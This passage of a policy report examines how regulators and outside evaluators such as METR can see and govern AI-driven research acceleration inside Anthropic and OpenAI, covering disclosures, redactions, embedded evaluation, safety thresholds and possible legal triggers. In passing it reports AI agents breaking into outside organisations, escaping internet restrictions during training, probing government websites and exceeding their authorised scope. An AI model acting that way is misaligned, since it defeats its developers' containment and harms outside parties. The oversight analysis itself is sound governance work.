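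| Share of Anthropic's acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% | METR's judgement | How much came from a late advance in training, since outsiders can't check the evidence |
| Speedup in Anthropic's system cards | At least 1.5 in September; 1.7 in a later card | Anthropic | The effect of its newest unreleased models |
| Merged code written by Claude | More than 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic | Whether engineers get more done |
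| Research work that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic, using its own models as raters | How much faster the research goes |
| "Automated research intern" | Achieved by September 2026 | OpenAI | How much time it saves after supervision |
| Researcher uplift, from an eightfold rise in merged code | About 2.5 | Kwa | How much the extra code is worth |
| Time that developers take with AI | 19% more in early 2025; 4% to 18% less in the second trial | METR | Gains among people who won't work without AI, or at frontier developers |
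| Staff estimates of their own productivity | About 12 times in October 2026 | Polls of Anthropic staff | Their actual productivity, or the speed of the company as a whole |
| AI agents working on the questions behind two unpublished papers | Original authors rejected both results | Kirgis and colleagues | How much agents help researchers who direct them |

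## What outsiders can observe inside a developer

Most of the figures on how fast AI research is speeding up come from a developer or from someone the developer gave access to. Anthropic invited METR to study its unreleased models, though no law required Anthropic to do so. A regulator who wanted the same data from another company would first have to show that the law applied, and the evidence for that might also be inside the company.

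Kwon and Casper describe this problem as circular. An agency normally establishes that an activity falls within its powers, then demands information, checks compliance and enforces the rules. To establish that its powers cover an internal model, the agency may need to know how much computing went into the training, what the model can do and whether staff use it for real work. But it can't demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

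Some laws avoid this circularity better than others. A developer that meets California's thresholds because of its products must also give the state summaries about model A, and the state doesn't have to prove anything about A. In the EU, whether the law covers A could depend on whether engineers in Dublin use it and whether its work is essential to a product, and only the company knows those facts.

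A company with no products is the hardest case, because outsiders may not know that it has trained a frontier model. Kwon and Casper note that under the proposed federal bill, a company could run a highly capable internal system for years in breach of its duty to cooperate. The Department of Energy would have no way to find out unless an employee spoke up or the company released the model. New York's register will identify developers but won't list their internal models.

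### Chips, buildings and released models

A developer can't easily hide its largest purchases. Chips, data centres and power contracts leave traces with suppliers, investors and local authorities. Outsiders can use these to estimate how much computing power the company has, but not to tell what it does with that power. The same cluster could be used to answer customers' questions, train a new model, or run thousands of copies of an existing model as they write the new model's training code.

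An outsider tracking computing power would probably have missed the acceleration at Anthropic, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as its cause.

Released models gave a late and ambiguous signal, since a single jump at Mythos could explain the public scores. Outside tests of a released model can also underestimate what the same model does for its developer. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that companies can run a model with far more computing than their customers use, perhaps 10,000 times as much. He doesn't offer that figure as a careful estimate, but if it is even roughly right, the underestimate could be large.

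### What companies choose to publish

A company's own reports can reveal things that outsiders would struggle to discover from purchases or products. Anthropic's risk report of 14 August disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that the company had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report also disclosed that filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on the 133 million chats between May 2025 and April 2026.

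They also had to wait for both. The lapse had begun 15 months before the public heard of it. The report covered events only up to 15 July, so it left out Models 3 and 4, which the public learned about from METR in November. The Indian Express reports that METR's data also included an unreleased model from 2022.

The company also decides which risks to discuss. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that the August report left cyberattacks out of its core threat models. Only two weeks earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations.

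AI companies publish different information about their automated research, so outsiders can't easily compare them. Sarma and colleagues found that the industry doesn't systematically report three basic quantities: how much AI research is automated, how much computing goes to experiments that AI directs, and how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas. Anthropic has published a figure for the first, reporting that Claude leads 26% of research work. OpenAI's report of a 100-fold rise in computing for internal coding agents relates to the second. But each company chose its own measure and could stop publishing it at any time. Even the developer might struggle to measure the third, because an idea can emerge from a long conversation between a researcher and a model.

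*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a more standard list of information to disclose. It sorts the list into four categories and considers the benefits and risks of disclosing each. The questions about model A are illustrations.

| Category | What a regulator might ask about model A |
|---|---|
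| Capabilities | How long a research task can A finish without help? |
| Usage | Does A grade B's training tasks, and how many copies of A are running? |
| Safety mitigations | Which of A's actions need a person's approval, and what monitors the rest? |
| Governance | Who can give A wider permissions, and who can overrule them? |

Developers could use the framework for public system cards or for the private reports they owe under laws in California, New York and the EU. Some of this information is risky to publish, because thieves could learn which internal model is the most capable and rivals could learn which research tasks A does well. A confidential report reduces both risks, but outside researchers, who might notice an implausible answer, wouldn't see it.

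Answers about usage would add the most to what regulators know now. Model reports already describe capabilities at release, but an outsider has almost no way to tell whether the company is using A for legal contracts or for work on B's training code. The company would still be reporting on itself, and a standard form doesn't make false answers easier to detect.

### Confidential filings with a state

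The quarterly summaries that large developers send to California give outsiders a better view inside the company, because they cover internal use and the company can't simply decide to stop sending them. Kwon and Casper point out that officials receive summaries rather than test results, methods or incident logs, and have no independent technical means of checking them. The state can pass a summary on to lawmakers, the governor or the federal government, but they will learn no more from it than the officials who first received it.

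An honest summary can still omit important information. The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report both gave defensible accounts of how much AI had sped up its research, but only the private version allowed that the speedup might exceed a factor of two. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, ETV Bharat reports. An official who had seen only the public version would have had no reason to ask about the information it left out.

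Faster research also means that each summary covers more progress. If progress becomes twice as fast, a summary every three months covers what used to be six months of progress. California would then need one every six or seven weeks to receive as many summaries per unit of progress as before. At 1.3 and 3 times the earlier rate, the ends of the range that METR considered possible, a three-month summary would cover about four and nine months of progress at the old rate, respectively.

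Writing the summary takes time too. If a company needs a month after the quarter ends, the earliest events in the summary are four months old when the state reads about them. If the company is working at twice its earlier rate, it has since made progress that would once have taken eight months. A regulator could cope with that delay if it only wanted a record of what happened. It would have much more trouble deciding whether a model should keep working, because the company might already have replaced it.

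### Incident reports

Incident reports can reach officials much sooner, within days after a company discovers a serious failure. They also concern specific events, which makes them easier to check than a general statement about risk. But the company has to notice the incident and decide that it meets the legal definition, and most of the known incidents of 2026 probably didn't meet it.

Kwon and Casper mainly criticize these reports for capturing failures without the normal operations that came before them, which leaves a regulator with nothing to compare a failure with. Anthropic found break-ins in six of the 141,006 test runs that it first reviewed, or about one in 23,500. It chose to publish the total. Without that number, the six cases could have come from a few dozen runs, which would suggest a far worse problem.

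A regulator who saw only incident reports would also learn nothing about research that went smoothly. If model A doubled the speed of work on model B without breaking any rules, the developer would have no incident to report.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can tell outsiders things the company would prefer to keep quiet. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for concerns and give monthly updates on any investigation.

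The definition of a protected employee may exclude some of the people who know most about model A. An engineer who makes training runs cheaper could see A take over most of the team's work, but probably isn't protected, because the job doesn't include assessing catastrophic risk. A safety researcher is protected but may work on something unrelated to A.

Kwon and Casper add that whistleblowers have to recognise a problem, understand why it matters to a regulator and accept a risk to their careers that legal protection doesn't remove. Recognising the problem can be hard. The people at OpenAI who saw test models reach the open internet in May could in principle have warned outsiders, but only if they had seen a stray connection as the start of something serious.

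Whistleblowing also works better when a company has broken a public commitment than when its research is moving too fast. If a company had published a rule that people must approve every training run, an employee could report that runs were starting without approval. Without such a rule, an employee worried about the pace of research may have data to support the concern but has no violation to report.

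### Information requests and subpoenas

An agency with the power to compel information doesn't have to rely on voluntary disclosure. The federal bill would let the Department of Energy demand code and model parameters, and EU officials can request further documents from the companies they regulate. No other channel offers as much raw material. Kwon and Casper object that these powers can go unused, because officials have to know what to request and from whom. Officials would also need people who could interpret the material, since a model's parameters are a huge collection of numbers with no record of which experiments the model designed.

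METR's work has made it much easier to write a request for documents from Anthropic. METR gave the company a report of about 100 pages, much of which Anthropic redacted before publication. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz supports the idea and thinks lawmakers should see the full report and everything else the company and Dario Amodei know about the subject.

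A subpoena would also avoid some of the harm that Anthropic says publication could do. The company fears that rivals would copy its methods, but lawmakers could read the report without showing it to rivals. Officials do leak, and each additional office with a copy makes a leak more likely. Still, the danger of informing competitors is a much better reason to withhold the evidence from the public than from Congress.

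A subpoena can obtain documents that already exist, so it works less well against a developer that has never let anyone measure how much AI speeds up its research. If companies expected subpoenas, some might decide to measure less.

### Outside reviews of a company's claims

In March 2025, a working group advising California on frontier AI argued in a draft report that tobacco and energy companies had known much more about risks than the public did, and that outside assessment could have given decision-makers the evidence they lacked. The draft, described in Transformer's *California's surprisingly good AI policy report*, recommended transparency, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and third-party evaluation. SB 53 has rules on the first three but doesn't require an outside audit, so a reviewer still needs the developer's cooperation.

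METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's claims on that basis. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research. In May, METR found that the evidence didn't adequately support this conclusion. Among other problems with Anthropic's staff survey, METR found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, such as internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

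METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of what had emerged since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own evaluations suggested that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one. The lack of public reports is evidence only because Anthropic had released the model, so a similar lack of reports about model A, which was never released, would not be evidence.

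The next review, published on 20 October, covered a different section of Anthropic's August report, the one on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight because they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It did neither, and METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions. This is somewhat reassuring, though the veto would have mattered most if the review had been damning.

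In May, METR could only object that Anthropic hadn't proved its case. By November, it had also seen the private August report and a large amount of other internal data. This access let it conclude that the company's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold, although the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

That answer came 113 days after the date it concerned. By then, at twice the earlier rate of progress, Anthropic had made more than seven months' worth of progress at the old pace and had finished training Models 3 and 4. The review is a valuable check on Anthropic's honesty and judgement, but it couldn't have informed a decision in July about how to use the July models.

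### METR's access and Anthropic's redactions

METR saw far more for its study of acceleration than any regulator is known to have seen. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each kind of training, scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of its speedup, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic staff also gave interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny.

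Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Its findings did depend on that material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

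Sam McCandlish, the responsible scaling officer who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, defended the redactions partly on safety grounds. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he argued that helping other companies go faster would worsen the risks that worry METR. He called this a trade-off and said Anthropic was still weighing it. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of the pace of progress and of where the company stands under its safety policy.

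His argument is reasonable for some of the evidence. If a new training method caused part of the acceleration, publishing it could speed up every competitor. But the same information is also worth a lot of money to Anthropic, so safety and commercial interest are both reasons to redact it. An outsider can't tell which of the two led to a particular redaction.

The public can't check METR's detailed estimates of the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of what might hold progress back, so readers can't test the finding that no major shortage lies ahead. METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Infobae reports that METR admits the study isn't transparent about its evidence. METR thinks the public has to rely on its judgement more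 than is ideal.

Trusting METR's honesty doesn't fully solve this, because honest experts can misread ambiguous data. Other specialists usually catch such mistakes by proposing another interpretation. Bloggers proposed one within days for the published chart of test scores, but nobody outside the two organisations can do so for the unpublished data.

METR had been able to publish more in the spring, when it ran a pilot examining the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Developers may find it easier to reveal that an agent could misbehave than why their research is speeding up, because only the second is useful to a competitor. If so, outside review will be weakest on the causes of the speedup, which matter most for automated research.

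### What became of the September pledges

The study of acceleration began before Amodei promised on 12 September to let evaluators work inside Anthropic, and McCandlish stressed that the study was separate from that promise. An embedded evaluator has continuing access, so it could watch model A start work on B in February instead of reconstructing events months later.

Anthropic named its first such evaluator within a week. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

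*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. A firm of Accenture's size doesn't depend on one client, but it helps businesses adopt AI and might not want a reputation for embarrassing the companies that make it.

The right to publish was harder to settle. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had promised them editorial independence. But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people quoted in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take their secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having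 company staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

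On 15 October, Anthropic announced that METR had started work inside the company. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. The table compares these tiers with METR's two earlier arrangements.

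| Arrangement | What the evaluator can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of the misalignment section, October 2026 | The internal version of one risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact any of it |
| METR's study of acceleration, November 2026 | Internal research data, scores for unreleased models, staff interviews | METR could share its main conclusions; Anthropic could redact anything non-public |
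| First tier, including SecureBio | What it needs for a narrow investigation | The evaluator needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second tier | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can object publicly |
| Third tier, METR's embedded team | Much of what an employee sees, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can redact within narrow categories, and METR can object publicly |

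SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also mentions early talks with Hugging Face, the victim of July's break-in.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six embedded METR evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it generally tries to share details when the need is great enough. The evaluators can't share their work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

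These terms should prevent some of the earlier problems. Anthropic has to set the redaction categories in advance, and METR can tell the public when it considers a redaction excessive. But Anthropic still lists details of training and computing power as things it can't publish, and those are likely to be the best evidence of why research is speeding up. METR could therefore know much more than it did in November and still be unable to show the public the evidence for its conclusions.

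OpenAI's promise is harder to assess because its replies to Reuters describe the terms it would accept but don't show that embedded evaluators have started work there. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR asked developers in general for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. An outsider could check most of these points for any developer that publishes its agreement with an evaluator.

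Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a public authority, and banks can't choose them. Anthropic and OpenAI select their own evaluators, and a developer can decline to invite any.

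## What could trigger binding conditions on internal research

If an outside evaluator finds that a model has doubled the speed of research, the evaluator can only report it unless someone has already decided what the company must then do. Laws on frontier AI mostly leave that decision to developers. The largest developers have set thresholds for automated research in their safety policies, and they judge for themselves whether they have crossed those thresholds.

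### The conditions companies have set for themselves

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains a threshold for automated research, which Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes in detail. Anthropic can meet it with a single model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It can also meet it through dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, which has several conditions:

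- Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would see in two years at baseline.
- The pace is double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest extended progress it has seen without that help.
- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate even further.

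The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement, "High" and "Critical". The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one level for accelerated research and another for automated research.

| Threshold | Definition | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model that could replace all its researchers, or a doubling of progress due largely to AI | Anthropic | Monitoring of critical development work, security research, alignment assessments, and risk reports with outside review |
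| OpenAI, High | A model that helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Tighter security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | The same | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
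| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Google's internal governance bodies | Tighter security, and a review of the safety case before large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | A model that can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same | The same review, with stricter security |

A company that tripled its pace with AI's help would be well past Anthropic's threshold and well short of OpenAI's Critical level. It would probably also have reached Google's acceleration level, but Google doesn't give a number for "substantially". OpenAI's Critical level is the only one in the table that requires a halt and the hardest to reach by speed alone. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its rules after the Hugging Face break-in.

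California's attorney general could in principle enforce some of these promises, because SB 53 allows suits against large developers that break their own published frameworks. But thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The attorney general may be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

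### How Anthropic came to declare its threshold met

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in a new version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). When Anthropic came close to its threshold that autumn, the policy no longer required it to stop if it crossed the threshold.

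The public learned how close Anthropic was from a document written for investors. On 26 October, the company published the registration statement for its share sale, filed with the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). In the statement, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

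In an amended version on 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, though it hadn't designated any current model as exceeding that threshold.

METR published its assessment three days later, which led Ajeya Cotra to conclude that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors in a second amendment that it had met the threshold after all, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress.

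The last two statements are compatible, as Zinner points out, because the system card is about one model and the filing is about where Anthropic's research is heading. It also makes sense to count expected progress, since a company that waits for finished models to show a doubling has already done the research that produced them. But outsiders can't check the expectation. METR wasn't allowed to publish the forecasts it saw, and Anthropic didn't tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

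Anthropic made this disclosure because of securities law. A company that sells shares to the public has to tell investors about its important risks and correct the description if it is no longer accurate. Two days after the second amendment, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic may have told California in a confidential summary that the public couldn't have read.

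But investor protection is an unreliable substitute for a reporting duty on AI. KJZZ reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has ruled out a share listing this year, so no public offering will prompt a similar disclosure from OpenAI in that time. A developer can also satisfy investors by describing a danger without doing anything about it. In Mowshowitz's reading of the same filing, Anthropic presents self-improvement as its core business plan and warns that without it the company would lose to its rivals.

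### What changed after the threshold

Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, although its policy already listed some. The company had planned to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it records critical AI development and uses AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic planned to have this monitoring and much stronger protection against theft in place by the time it reached the threshold.

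Some of the monitoring existed by August. An automated monitor checked every action by agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform before the agents could carry it out, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A policy that covers "everything" would also have to include less-used platforms.

Anthropic has finished another of the planned measures, an automated way to find prompts that get past its safeguards. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives a completion date of 6 October, almost three months ahead of schedule. The company judged the system against outsiders who had earned rewards for getting past its biological-weapons filters. This should help stop customers from misusing a released model, but it does little about an internal model that writes its successor's training code.

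UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic doesn't currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to design frontier models without meaningful human oversight, and that it is also considering adding a condition to its policy to preserve that oversight. The policy contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

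### Triggers a regulator could count

Lawmakers could copy Anthropic's threshold or choose a different trigger. A good trigger would be measurable, hard to evade and met early enough to prevent harm.

Training compute is the easiest trigger to measure. A company knows how many chips it used and for how long, and it can estimate the total before a run begins. Outsiders can roughly check the figure against the company's data centres. A compute trigger could therefore apply to model A while it was still training in January.

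Developers could gradually fall below a fixed compute limit without breaking any rule. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> next year and 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> the year after. Lawmakers would have to keep lowering the limit, which would then cover more companies that automate little research.

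A compute trigger would almost certainly have applied to Anthropic in October 2026, as it would have a year earlier. This trigger can identify a frontier developer but can't show when the developer's research starts to speed up.

A trigger could be based on internal use, which changes as research is automated. Business Today reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, and that its research and engineering agents made more than a billion decisions that month. A law that applied to any company with 10,000 research agents would probably have covered Anthropic. But a company could avoid this by combining ten agents into one or moving work to another platform. A law could instead count the computing time agents use, which is harder to disguise, though it wouldn't show whether the agents were designing a new model or tidying old code.

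The trigger might work better if it were based on what a model is allowed to do. A duty could begin when a company lets a model change training code or launch a training run without a person's approval. Inspectors could check this in the company's access records, and the duty would start before the model had done any damage. Companies might try to avoid the duty by giving the permission to an ordinary program that the model controls, so the law would have to cover indirect access too.

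### Why METR's estimate can't settle whether progress had doubled

A trigger based on measured acceleration is closest to what worries people, but it is the hardest to apply. METR's main estimate for Anthropic is 1.9 times the old rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so it is unclear whether the rate has doubled.

If the uncertainty roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the true figure has about a 37% chance of exceeding two when the curve is centred on 1.9, and about a 56% chance when it is centred on the middle of METR's interval. A regulator could hardly justify fining a company or stopping its research on either probability.

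If the estimate stayed at 1.9, METR would need an interval about six times as narrow to rule out a doubling. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so this would take roughly 37 times as many independent data points. Even that wouldn't remove the disagreement between methods, which gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimated speedup also depends on the baseline. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR wrote that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025, which suggests a speedup of 2. Against the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, the speedup is 1.9.

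The speedup is smaller still when compared with what would have happened without AI, a comparison Anthropic's policy also calls for. If AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, other causes raised the rate from 1 to about 1.2, and 1.9 is 1.6 times that. The same calculation gives speedups of 1.4 and 2.1 for the ends of METR's interval. Anthropic could therefore use the same evidence to report a doubling, a near-doubling or a speedup well short of double.

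A law could reduce this problem by putting the burden of proof on the developer. METR's evidence isn't enough to show either that progress has doubled or that it hasn't, so the condition would apply if Anthropic had to disprove the doubling, but not if a regulator had to prove it. Lawmakers could also set the trigger for a light duty, such as notifying a regulator, at 1.5 instead of two. Anthropic would have reached that trigger on METR's main estimate, but not on the estimate of 1.4 that included every developer's models.

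A developer could evade an acceleration trigger by choosing a favourable baseline, running fewer benchmarks or delaying the final test of a model until after a reporting date. The measurement is also late, since METR dates the change in Anthropic's pace to October 2025 but published its findings 13 months later.

The people best placed to judge were also unsure about earlier models. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't, according to Zinner.

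### Research that AI leads, and decisions that people approve

The share of research that AI leads may rise before faster progress shows up in new models. At Anthropic, AI led 26% of the work in August and was at least a collaborator in more than 90%. A trigger set at a 25% AI-led share would have applied in October, assuming the share hadn't fallen since August. A trigger set at 50% probably wouldn't have, because the share would have had to nearly double in two months.

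The company decides which tasks to count and how to score them, and Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method. A manager could keep a task below the "leads" level by having an engineer step in halfway, even if the engineer added nothing. Companies may now want a high figure because it impresses investors, but a law that imposed conditions at 25% would give them a reason to report a figure just below that.

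Loss of human approval is a better trigger for a firm limit, because people who no longer approve research decisions can't reliably stop a dangerous one. It is easy to record whether somebody signed off on a training run, but much harder to tell whether that person understood it.

People can't approve every decision that AI agents make. Anthropic's agents made a billion decisions in August, and spending ten seconds on each would take about 2.8 million hours, or a month's work for more than 17,000 people. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Mowshowitz. It uses automated monitors for most of the reviewing. The monitors blocked about one decision in 47,000 and sent people around 50 high-priority cases a week.

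A law would therefore have to list the decisions that need a person's approval, such as starting a large training run, changing how a model is scored or giving an agent wider permissions. An auditor could test the reviewers by secretly adding seriously flawed proposals and counting how many they caught. If the reviewers approved most of them, their approval would be weak evidence that a proposal was sound.

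Anthropic wouldn't have met this trigger in October, because METR found that people were still in control of the research. But by the time a company did meet it, people might already have lost their best chance to intervene.

| Trigger | Can a regulator measure it? | Can a company evade it? | Is it early enough? | Anthropic in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, fairly well | Yes, as algorithms improve | Yes, before or during training | Almost certainly met, as it was before the acceleration |
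| Extent of internal use | Yes, from logs and permissions | Partly, by relabelling agents or moving them | Yes, when the use begins | Met at a limit of 10,000 agents |
| Measured acceleration | Only roughly | Yes, through the choice of baseline and tests | No, unless forecasts count | Unclear for a doubling; met at 1.5 on METR's main estimate |
| Share of research led by AI | Only with the company's ratings | Yes, by reclassifying tasks | Probably | Met at 25%; probably not at 50% |
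| Loss of human approval | Signatures yes, understanding with difficulty | Yes, by approving without reading | Possibly not | Not met |

A law could combine several of these triggers. It could use compute to decide which companies it covers and internal use to start basic duties. It could require closer inspection when AI leads a rising share of research or when measurements show research accelerating, and require human approval of the most consequential decisions throughout.

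### What a trigger could require

A trigger that often gives false alarms is acceptable if its consequences are minor. Notification is the least demanding response, because the company only has to tell a regulator that it has started using model A for research or expects its progress to double. The regulator could then ask for details while A was still in use. Notification alone doesn't make A any safer, and a company can disclose a lot while leaving out the evidence, as Anthropic did in its filing.

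An outside audit would test the company's claims, but it would cost more and take longer. Like METR's review of the July models, it could come too late to affect how the company uses the model.

A law could instead require a company to produce a safety case before acting, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases before training runs. In the example, the company would have to produce one for model B in February. It might argue that B can't reach the internet during training, that A can't secretly change how B is graded, and that thieves couldn't steal B's parameters.

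Much of this evidence would be about A and the training system, because B doesn't exist yet. Nobody knows exactly what B will be able to do, so the safety case could set a limit on its abilities and a schedule for tests during training. If B exceeded the limit, the company would have to stop and make a new safety case. This is better than waiting until the model is finished, because by then the company has spent the money and has every reason to use the model.

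But somebody has to judge the argument. thezvi raises this problem with Amodei's November plan for mandatory risk assessments and expects that a less willing company could easily game the requirements. A regulator with no technical staff would have to accept a well-written case.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that companies would have to finish these assessments before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and that regulators could block either step if the risk was unacceptable. SB 53 does not give any official the power to block these steps.

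Human sign-off would be less burdensome than a pause if the law limited it to important decisions. A named person who had to approve each large training run would have a strong incentive to ask questions, especially if legally responsible for the decision. Sign-off wouldn't slow research much if the proposals were good, so it is better at protecting human control than at limiting speed.

A pause is the only response that clearly limits the speed of research, and it needs the strongest evidence because it can do a company so much harm. If a regulator stopped Anthropic for six weeks because it wrongly believed that research speed had doubled, the company would lose much of its lead over its rivals. But the research might be over by the time the regulator was sure. Lawmakers could make the first pause short and automatic, then require better evidence to extend it.

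Whatever the response, a company needs time to prepare. It would be hard to build secure data centres or train inspectors in the weeks after a company announced that its research had doubled in speed. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), which came out of a workshop, sets two thresholds for automated research, pairs them with measurable indicators, and recommends steps for developers to take before they reach the thresholds.

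### What the 2026 pauses achieved

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 without any law requiring it. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning intended for the deployment of its latest models. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and stopped external cybersecurity evaluations, according to its August post on alignment and security.

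These pauses show that a developer can stop expensive work even when its rivals continue. They also gave both companies time to improve their controls. But on 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The pause therefore hadn't fixed containment everywhere at OpenAI.

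OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models, a much broader pause than the one in August. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), linked the broader pause to the incident on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. No outside body had set the conditions for stopping or had to approve the restart.

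OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters.

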